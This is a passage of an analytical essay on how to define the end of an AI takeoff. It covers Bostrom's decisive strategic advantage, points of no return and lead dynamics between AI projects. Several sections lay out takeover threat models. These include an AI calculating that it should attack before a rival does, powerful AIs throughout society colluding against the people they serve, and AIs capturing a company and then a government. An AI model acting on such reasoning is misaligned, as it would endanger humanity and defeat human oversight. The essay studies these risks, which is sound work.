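# Consequence-defined endpoints of an AI takeoff: decisive strategic advantage, the point of no return and full automation of cognitive labour

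## Where a takeoff ends: test scores, economic growth or effects on the world

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from about human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that takes. The usual starting point is human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly all the cognitive tasks people can do. The usual endpoint is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Wikipedia). His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave the subject much of its vocabulary, uses the same starting point and endpoint.

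Bostrom distinguished between a slow takeoff, which lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one, which lasts months or years, and a fast one, which lasts minutes to days. The length determines which responses are feasible. Over decades, people could pass laws, negotiate treaties and develop whole new research fields. In a takeoff of a few days, they would have to rely on whatever safeguards they already had.

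He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one, for reasons that *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lays out. The model is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by adding effort. Bostrom argued that once AI reaches human level, it attracts more money and attention, which raises optimisation power. Later, at a point he called crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the effort, so each improvement speeds up the next. If recalcitrance falls or holds steady meanwhile, growth becomes explosive. The writer who summarised this argument did not think it held. One reason, given in a comment beneath the summary, is that crossover seems to require a project to come close to rivalling the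 rest of the world as a source of useful inputs, and projects attract more effort all the time without doing so.

All of this assumes that people know when a takeoff has ended. The research group AI Impacts lists Bostrom's three speeds and notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander forecasts the time from one starting point to different endpoints. He starts from AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives even odds of reaching AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of that point. He gives even odds of reaching AI that could compress a century of technological progress into one year, given its own labs and factories, within ten years, and a one-in-four chance that it takes more than fifty. These are one person's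 guesses, but changing only the endpoint raises his median takeoff from four years to ten.

### Why the end is harder to place than the start

The start of a takeoff is not sharply defined either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because human competence is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks. It calls the term a sociological comparison, not a definition.

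The choice of which humans to compare an AI with is arbitrary, but once researchers have made it, they can give both the same tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten domains of intelligence, which it takes from a psychological theory of human cognition and measures with adapted human tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a glaring weakness. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from a taxonomy of the human abilities that an AGI should match.

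No person's abilities mark the other end, superintelligence, and nobody has fixed how far above human performance a system must be to reach it. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, grades performance as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. Strongly superhuman means better than all humans by a significant margin, but he gives no figure for the margin, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Bostrom described a speed superintelligence that does what a person does but faster, a collective one made of many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence that can do intellectual work people cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's notes on that chapter, points out that the idea of running a mind ten times faster is clear enough, but it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of its thinking by ten.

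Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) tries to define where a takeoff ends. It starts from the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. The score is a continuum, with no threshold at which superintelligence begins. To make the term concrete, the paper describes a system that reliably beats groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

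They also restrict the experts to the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the human baseline would keep rising, because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task.

Genewein and colleagues concede that a benchmark requiring tens of thousands of experts to spend a decade grading one AI system would be completely impractical. They also concede that no existing benchmark measures *general* superhuman performance, and that people who received a superintelligence and gave it only mundane work would not recognise it. One existing test, *ASI-Bench* (2026), does have superintelligence in its name. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building its 60 research projects across 11 scientific fields, and the test withdraws guidance on method step by step to measure how far an AI gets alone. A full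 score would show that AI can carry out research projects of the kind human experts set, but not that it exceeds those experts by a wide margin in everything.

### How capable AI is in late 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 made the weakness of test scores clear. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so the AI must explore, work out the goal and plan. That spring, the leading models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

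In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Every leading model had failed the test in spring. By 17 November, ARC Prize's results page showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, scores too close together for the test to still be useful for comparing the leading models.

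Genewein and colleagues list other achievements that are not test scores: a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft patches.

People disagree about whether this amounts to human-level AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch, having just called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the remark as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) replied that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted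 empirical test exists. The evidence it surveys is uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. ARC Prize does not treat a full score on its puzzles as proof of AGI, because, as R&D World reports, the puzzles are bounded and deterministic, while real tasks are open-ended.

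So a model can score near the maximum on a test designed to be hard for AI while informed people still disagree about whether the takeoff has started. Nobody can tell from the scores whether one company or country could now overpower the rest, whether people could still change course, or how much of the world's office work AI could take over next year, all of which a government would want to know.

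### Three families of endpoint

Writers have defined the end of a takeoff by AI's capabilities, by economic growth or by effects on the world. A capability endpoint is a level of skill, such as a score on some future test or Alexander's threshold of AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields.

Economic endpoints are rates of growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year. His endpoint is therefore the first year in which world output doubles. Statisticians already collect the figures. The drawback is that AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks hold output back, as Tom Davidson noted in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy.

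Consequence-defined endpoints are fixed by what AI can do to the world. Three of them recur in the literature.

"Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for an advantage sufficient to achieve complete world domination. One actor holds it over all the others, so it depends on how far behind the rivals are as well as how good the leader's AI is.

The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer significantly change how the transition to advanced AI turns out. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that this point might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AI or world output doubles in four years.

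Full automation of cognitive labour means that AI can do every cognitive task in the economy at least as well and as cheaply as people. In Davidson's report, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks and ends at roughly full automation.

### Capacity and exercise, ability and event

Two distinctions run through arguments about these endpoints, and people who talk past each other have often missed one of them.

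Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. An actor that used its advantage could create what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, but it has the advantage whether or not it does so. Pimpale (2026), in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, offers the early Cold War as the nearest historical analogue: the United States alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers favoured a preventive war, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. Pimpale nevertheless disagrees with Bostrom's definition and argues that the test should include plausible political will, because a weapon that its owner would never fire can hardly count as decisive. Under Bostrom's definition, an actor reaches the endpoint as soon as it has the power, but under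 Pimpale's, a cautious democracy may reach it later than a reckless dictator with the same technology, or never.

Alexander's version of the point of no return has the same structure. It is the point at which humans could no longer stop an AI *if* it wanted to eliminate them. Given the safety work companies now do, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs to reach that point will want to, which leaves an 80% chance that they will be able to destroy humanity without wanting to.

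The other distinction is between what AI can do and what has happened in the world, such as a doubling of world output. Davidson's phrase "readily automate" describes ability. It means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority, so it can be true before any office workers have been replaced. Alexander thinks the effects could come long after the ability. He gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. His median for reaching superhuman AI is four years, so he expects superhuman systems to appear before human-level ones have finished spreading through the economy.

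Some milestones require AI systems to be deployed as well as to have the necessary skills. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed watching for a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. The milestone remains unmet if AI has all the necessary skills but people still build and repair the power plants. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as a strength because she expects AI companies and chip factories to automate as fast as they can once the skills exist, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

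Kokotajlo's point of no return can have the opposite problem. It is defined by the options people have left, so it can pass without any visible event. In one of his examples, the AI involved is not very capable outside persuasion.

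## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

The term comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" high enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Bostrom used it to ask whether one AI project will get so far ahead that it can dictate the future, or whether many projects will advance together with none clearly ahead. Nearly every part of the definition leaves something unspecified.

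### Who holds the advantage, and over whom

Bostrom writes mostly about projects, meaning the companies, governments or teams that build AI. But he warns that a superintelligent system might be able to overpower everyone, including the people who built it, in which case the AI would hold the advantage rather than the project.

When humans hold a decisive strategic advantage, it can be unclear which group of them holds it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Scientists and engineers created the weapon under military control, the government directed the military, and the government answered to voters, who made up about a tenth of the world's adults. One could say that a few officials held the bomb, or that all of those voters did. The same ambiguity would arise with an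 AI company that answers to a board, a regulator and a president.

The holder must also be able to act as a single agent. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her reading group notes on the book, points out that all the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. A coalition can act as a single agent if it can bind its members. Pimpale's example, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, is an enforceable treaty that sets up a joint international AI project and punishes countries that defect. He thinks the treaty would give the advantage to the collective leadership of the countries in charge.

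World domination has to mean domination of everyone else combined, since a lead over the nearest rival is not enough if the rivals can pool what they have. The comparison also changes over time. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A few regiments with machine guns could have beaten any army of that time, but nearly every army now has machine guns. So no technology or fixed level of AI skill is decisive in itself. An AI system that would let its owner dominate the world if nobody else had anything like it might give very little advantage a year later, once five competitors had caught up.

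### How sure, and how complete

"Sufficient" could mean that an attempt to take over would certainly succeed, or only that it probably would. Bostrom gives no probability. Kokotajlo reads the word loosely, noting in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a holder might try to take over the world and fail through bad luck. On that reading, the advantage is a good chance of winning, but how good the chance must be still has to be decided. One member of Grace's reading group imagined the United States of the 1940s with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed. The definition doesn't specify whether those odds are enough.

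"Complete world domination" is not much clearer, but Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top, makes it more specific. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists two of a singleton's powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. If domination means having these powers, whoever conquers the world must also be able to stay in power and govern it.

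A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. It could also have no ruler. Bostrom would count it as a singleton if every advanced culture came to share the same values, or if a moral code spread to everyone because its followers gave each other preferential treatment. A machine singleton might do nothing except guarantee security, and people would hardly notice it from day to day. All these versions could solve problems of global coordination, such as how to stop an arms race. The danger is that if a singleton turned bad, there would be no other states to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers, as there are when an ordinary state turns bad. Bostrom nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

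So a singleton can arise without a decisive strategic advantage, through agreement or a slow convergence of values.

### Why a holder might not use it

Bostrom gives several reasons why people who could take over the world might decline to. One is that people value each extra unit of wealth or land less than the last. Few would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and few states would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. Both gambles break even on average. An agent that valued every extra unit equally would be indifferent to them, and would accept them at slightly better odds. Bostrom worries that an AI might value resources this way.

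People also follow rules other than maximising, such as settling for what is good enough, refusing to do certain things whatever the benefit, or acting as they think a person in their position should. They are unsure what seizing power would bring, since even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can do the same to fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules in place.

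The last reason is that conquest by nuclear war would have meant appalling losses of life, money and reputation, even for a country whose enemies had no nuclear weapons. Better technology could reduce these losses. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without injuring anybody, or one that could persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily.

Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would be more likely than earlier powers to use it. The argument from cost is the strongest support for this, because it applies to any holder, human or machine. The arguments about an AI's motives are weaker because they describe only what an AI could be like. An AI trained to respect limits might be as reluctant as any cautious government. Some AIs would also face the problem of conspirators. Bostrom assumes a single unified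 agent, but thousands of copies with different instructions and owners might have as much trouble trusting each other as people do.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, according to Carnegie Council (2010). Bostrom thinks the United States may have held a decisive military lead during those four years and for a while afterwards, or at least could have built one. He describes two ways it could have tried to use the bomb to establish a singleton.

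The hard way was to build up the arsenal as fast as possible and then threaten or carry out a first strike against the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for launching or threatening a strike. The gentler way was to trade the monopoly for a strong world authority. The United States tried a version of this with the Baruch Plan in June 1946 (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Under the plan, an international agency would have taken control of nuclear technology and of uranium and thorium mining, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan. He also had his own bomb programme, which had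 been running since early 1943 (Stimson Center, *80 Years with the Bomb*).

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander assumes that the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union and "automatically" won, and he thinks superintelligence would be decisive in the same sense. One participant in the discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought that the United States probably could have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but wanted to hear from someone who knew the history better. In Grace's reading group, a sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942. The sceptic added that it had good air defences in 1945, that there were no missiles to get past them, and that losing a few cities might only have provoked Stalin into overrunning the rest of Europe.

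Part of this disagreement is about what the bomb had to achieve. Wrecking the Soviet nuclear programme would have taken the least force, and defeating the Soviet Union would have taken more. Governing the world afterwards, including a devastated Soviet Union and perhaps an occupied Western Europe, would have been harder still. Only that would count as complete domination, which the bomb might not have achieved even if it could have wrecked the Soviet nuclear programme.

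Bostrom leaves open whether the United States already had a decisive strategic advantage or could only have gained one. In the first year it had only a few bombs. It could have built many more, but a country that needs two years of effort to gain a decisive advantage does not have one yet. The American advantage might have begun in 1945, in a later year when the arsenal was large enough, or never. People still disagree about whether the best historical example meets the definition, even with archives and eight decades of hindsight, which suggests that the moment could be hard to recognise with AI.

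### Destroying everyone, and capturing a state from within

An actor may be able to destroy the world without being able to rule it. One view on the EA Forum is that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, or the threat of it, and might require that nobody can successfully attack the holder, now or in the future. Suppose an AI launches an attack that kills everyone and also wrecks the power plants and data centres it runs on. That AI never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it could not have ruled anything afterwards. If the AI survived, with robots to maintain it, the outcome for the victims would be the same, but the AI would easily meet the definition because nobody would be left to oppose it.

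An actor can gain power over others by threatening to destroy them, but only if they cannot make the same threat in return. This is why nuclear retaliation matters so much to this debate.

Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's reading group, argued that small groups with new technology normally lose to large ones. Unless its discovery is enormous, he argued, a group that keeps it secret will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which would make it equivalent to an economy of about ten trillion dollars. A thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

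A group can gain a decisive strategic advantage without outproducing the world if it can take over a large existing institution, such as a government. In Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a company gains control of the American government through lobbying and activism enhanced by technology, and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than through war. Usually, AIs that the company built or bought have already taken over the company. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, so much of his disagreement with Kokotajlo was about whether a small group could gain control of such a country.

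The reading group debated a historical parallel: Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Critics objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to European diseases, and that they also took rulers hostage and were joined by large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy. The conquests are good evidence that a small force can exploit other people's quarrels. They are weaker evidence about the size of the conquerors' technological lead, because nobody can separate the effect of steel and horses from that of smallpox.

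Bostrom's wording can include a takeover from within a state, since it covers "other advantages" besides technology. But the group must be able to capture the state, and the state must be able to dominate the world, because a coup in a country without a decisive lead gives the plotters only that country. If the country does have such a lead, any group that can seize its government holds the advantage, and an analyst who only compares countries with each other will miss that group.

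### Whether willingness belongs in the definition

Pimpale wants a test that is easier to apply than domination. He says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could, acting alone, keep all others from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. He reasons that such an actor would eventually dominate the world.

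This is clearer, because one can ask whether a particular weapon could shut down a rival's laboratories. But the word "eventually" leaves a gap unexplained. A country that cannot build better AI than the leader's still has its territory, taxes and existing weapons, and might keep them for decades. The leader would have a veto over new technology, which is a great deal of power but less than Bostrom's singleton has.

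Pimpale's other change is to require the will to use the advantage. He imagines a biological weapon that kills 99% of people and spares a chosen few who are immune. A terrorist group might be prepared to use it, but a democracy would not, so he counts it as decisive only for the terrorists. In the early Cold War, for example, Eisenhower rejected the kind of war that his generals were considering because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

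A stronger argument for including will is that some advantages work through threats, and a threat works only if people believe it. The Soviet Union kept building its bomb throughout the American monopoly, so its leaders either did not expect a first strike or feared one less than they feared having no bomb. If the United States could not frighten Stalin into stopping, its reluctance to strike had also reduced its ability to coerce.

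Even so, it seems better to leave will out of the definition. Will can change overnight, through an election, a coup or the theft of an AI system, while the technology stays the same. Under Pimpale's definition, a country could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage on inauguration day and lose it four years later. Will also depends on how much harm the action would do. Alexander suggests that superintelligence might allow a bloodless change of regime, and a government that would never burn twenty cities might be willing to do that. If the holder is an AI, its motives may be the hardest thing to find out, and a definition that depended on them would leave people unable to tell whether they had reached the endpoint.

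One can answer the argument about threats without making will part of the definition, by asking whether the actor would succeed if it decided to dominate the world, counting the threats it would then be ready to carry out. By that test, American reluctance in the 1940s does not matter, and the open question is whether the United States had the military power to succeed. The likelihood that an actor would decide to dominate the world is a separate estimate. Alexander's 20% chance that the first AIs able to destroy humanity will want to is such an estimate, and it would make no sense if being able to do something included wanting to do it.

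Pimpale is assessing which possible weapons and strategies deserve worry, so it is reasonable for him to exclude those that nobody would use. Excluding them is less useful for dating the end of a takeoff.

### Whether total domination is too high a bar

Bostrom's threshold is too high for some purposes. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower one, the major strategic advantage, which is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

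His main reason is that an AI might act before it could win outright. An AI with hostile aims would wait until it was sure of success only if nobody else was about to move. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 20% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 75% chance that a rival AI will strike first and shut it out. Waiting then gives it only a 15% chance (a quarter of 60%), so it does better to attack now. The attack will probably fail, and millions of people may die in it. An AI might also have smaller ambitions from the start, such as gaining enough freedom of action to defend itself against stronger AIs.

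Sotala also doubts that superintelligence is necessary. An AI that was outstanding at manipulating people, breaking into computers or designing diseases could do enormous harm while being mediocre at everything else. The skill it would need depends on the world's defences. In biological warfare, for example, the required skill rises as countries get better at stopping epidemics. A catastrophe that left most people alive could still weaken governments and make planning harder just when another AI project was going wrong.

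Sotala's threshold is clearly the more useful of the two for deciding when an AI system has become too dangerous to release, because an AI that could kill a hundred million people would be too dangerous even if it could not rule the survivors. But the threshold is too low to mark the end of a takeoff. Sotala himself observes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with no more than human intelligence, so people have had a major strategic advantage for decades without any help from AI. Bostrom's higher threshold marks something with no clear precedent, the point at which one actor could determine everyone else's future.

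It can still miss the loss of that future. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems because doing so is profitable, until the AIs make all the decisions, though no single one of them could have conquered anybody. Kokotajlo has moved away from decisive strategic advantage for similar reasons, and writes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he now thinks more in terms of points of no return. In the disaster he had come to find most plausible, many powerful AI systems already at work throughout society join together and turn on the people they serve, much as in a coup. Together they might well have a decisive strategic advantage, but until they joined forces there would have been no single holder to watch.

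## How large a technological lead must be, and whether it lasts

Bostrom judged the chance of a decisive strategic advantage partly by comparing the length of the takeoff with the lags between rivals in earlier technology races. In his historical examples, which Grace summarises, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A rival two years behind goes through nearly all of a decades-long takeoff alongside the leader, but if the takeoff lasts a few days, the leader can finish before the rival has begun. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

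Even a rival that has begun its own takeoff may fall far behind if progress accelerates. Suppose some measure of the leader's capability doubles after six months, then after another three months, then after another six weeks, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. By the end of the twelfth month, the leader has passed its tenth doubling and scores more than 1,000 times what it did at the start. A rival three months behind on the same path has doubled its score only twice, so the three-month lag now corresponds to a more than 250-fold difference in capability.

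*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes an extreme case in which an American goes to sleep with China six months ahead in AI and wakes up to find that China has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships. The essayist is sceptical because AI systems often run short of computing power, which would slow their attempts to improve themselves.

The lag also depends on how easily rivals can copy the leader. Bostrom thought a project watching the leader closely might still need months to switch to the leader's approach. One member of Grace's reading group objected that a government able to watch that closely could run the leader's code. Another replied that the follower might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers.

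### A thirty-year lead at industrial speed

Bostrom's comparison seems to imply that a decisive advantage is unlikely if AI progress is gradual and many projects share it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one was possible even then. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

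Kokotajlo started from the claim that a thirty-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. He made this more precise with the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier. For instance, Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten everyone in 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. A few advanced countries did divide up most of the world, and he thought each was held back mainly by the others.

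The examples are persuasive about battles at sea and in the air, but less so about complete domination, because a navy that can sink every other navy still cannot occupy a continent. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, but he was fairly confident of the claim.

He reasoned that if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, an advantage that once required a thirty-year lead now requires a lead of between about four months and three years. Leads of that size are common. He thought a one-year gap was normal between technology projects, especially the rare ones with enormous budgets.

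The leader would then have to stay ahead, and many people doubted that it could, because no project makes more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project publishes each of its discoveries or keeps it private. Everyone can use the published discoveries, but only the leader can use its own private ones. The leader therefore has more discoveries to work with than any single rival, even though its rivals together make far more.

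The model works only if discoveries stay private. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to grow much more slowly than research, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. He also thought a leading project could afford to go several years without selling its discoveries. When he wrote, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. England tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one laboratory does.

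Rivals could also pool their discoveries against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking to each other. If a coalition succeeded, he would count it as another project, and it could gain the decisive advantage itself.

In the scenario he found plausible, the leading companies become secretive, and the top one is a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months midway through the takeoff, which he equated with 15 to 150 years at the speed of the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast as it was then. At the speeds he started from, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and 5 years is well short of his own threshold.

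### Why a lead in discoveries can shrink in time

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead counted in private discoveries with a lead counted in time. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the mistake, which, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught.

Suppose the leader has 30 discoveries that its closest rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 a year. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 a year and needs only 0.3 years. Doubling the lead to 60 discoveries would still leave the leader only 0.6 years ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need a lead of 300.

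Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. The same happens with the projects if each keeps all its discoveries private and progresses in proportion to what it already knows. If 90% of the leader's new discoveries instead come from published research, that research acts like a strong wind behind both cars and provides most of the acceleration. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

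The original argument overlooked that the required lead stays the same when counted in discoveries. At 10 discoveries a year, a thirty-year lead is 300 discoveries. At 100 a year, the three-year lead that Kokotajlo thought would replace it is also 300. Before a takeoff, the three-year leads that companies often have amount to 30 discoveries, a tenth of what they would need. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

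He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years during the takeoff would probably be decisive, and that leads of that length were common beforehand. He also thought that if one company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. The company would still benefit from research done elsewhere, but much more of its progress would come from its own work. In the discussion beneath the review, he agreed that leaks might not speed up as much as research does, which would make a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth. He was unsure whether this was enough to offset the automatic shrinkage of the lead.

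How far ahead a leader can get depends a great deal on its size. Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had borrowed, doubted that a company could get far enough ahead but accepted that a major power could, and that it would need less and less time to do so as progress accelerated. A major power can supply much of its own research, which a company usually can't, so it depends less on what the rest of the world publishes.

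Christiano allowed for one exception, in a comment in Grace's reading group. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% of them. He thought this unlikely, because people would probably see the change coming and bid up the value of AI research beforehand. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate such a company's assets than to let it seize theirs.

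### A rival one step behind

Even a leader that keeps its lead may not be far enough ahead, since its rivals' AI will be improving too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this to argue against countries trying to build AGI before their competitors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI rising through a series of capability levels. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level, N, an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including those at level N−1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that the leader must be many levels ahead, for example at level 30 when its rival is at level 15. If so, a country could reach every level first and never be able to dominate the country just behind it.

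How much this matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI takes thirty years to climb thirty levels, a rival six months behind is half a level behind. If it takes one year, the same rival is fifteen levels behind. The objection to a decisive advantage is therefore strong in a slow takeoff and much weaker in a fast one, unless the rival can shorten its lag.

Rivals can narrow a technological lead in several ways. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so following can be cheaper than leading. A follower can also steal the leader's model, or distil it by training its own model on the answers the leader's model gives. On a five-level security scale, where the highest level would stop the best-resourced governments, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think any quick fix is very unlikely to bring them to level 4 or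 5. Governments that expect to lose may also turn to sabotage or attack data centres.

However, a thief who steals a model gets the leader's AI only as it was on the day of the theft, and needs enough chips and skilled people to run and improve it. If the leader then advances another fifteen levels in six months, the thief will have to steal again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that large leads could arise if each new AI finds more efficient ways to train the next, but they call the question open.

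They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who conclude from the history of other general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly, because armies need large numbers of weapons. The need to produce those weapons is also a problem for Kokotajlo's conversion of thirty years into a few months. Germany in 1939 had already built its tanks and aircraft, but a country that gains the equivalent of thirty years of knowledge in four months still has to manufacture the weapons it has learned to design, unless its advantage works mainly through software.

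### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

These arguments leave out what a leader could do with the money it earns from AI. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models a leading and a following bloc of countries over twenty years. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which a head start reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot catch up on relevant timescales. Such an advantage gives the leader resources, but Sytsma does not claim that the leader could use them to coerce anyone.

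The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: in the quality of their technology (Δx), in how widely they deploy AI in the economy (Δz), and in their hardware (Δh). Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, a gap of 1 means that the leader is about 2.7 times ahead, and a gap of 4.6 means that it is 100 times ahead. The equations give the yearly change in each:

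change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

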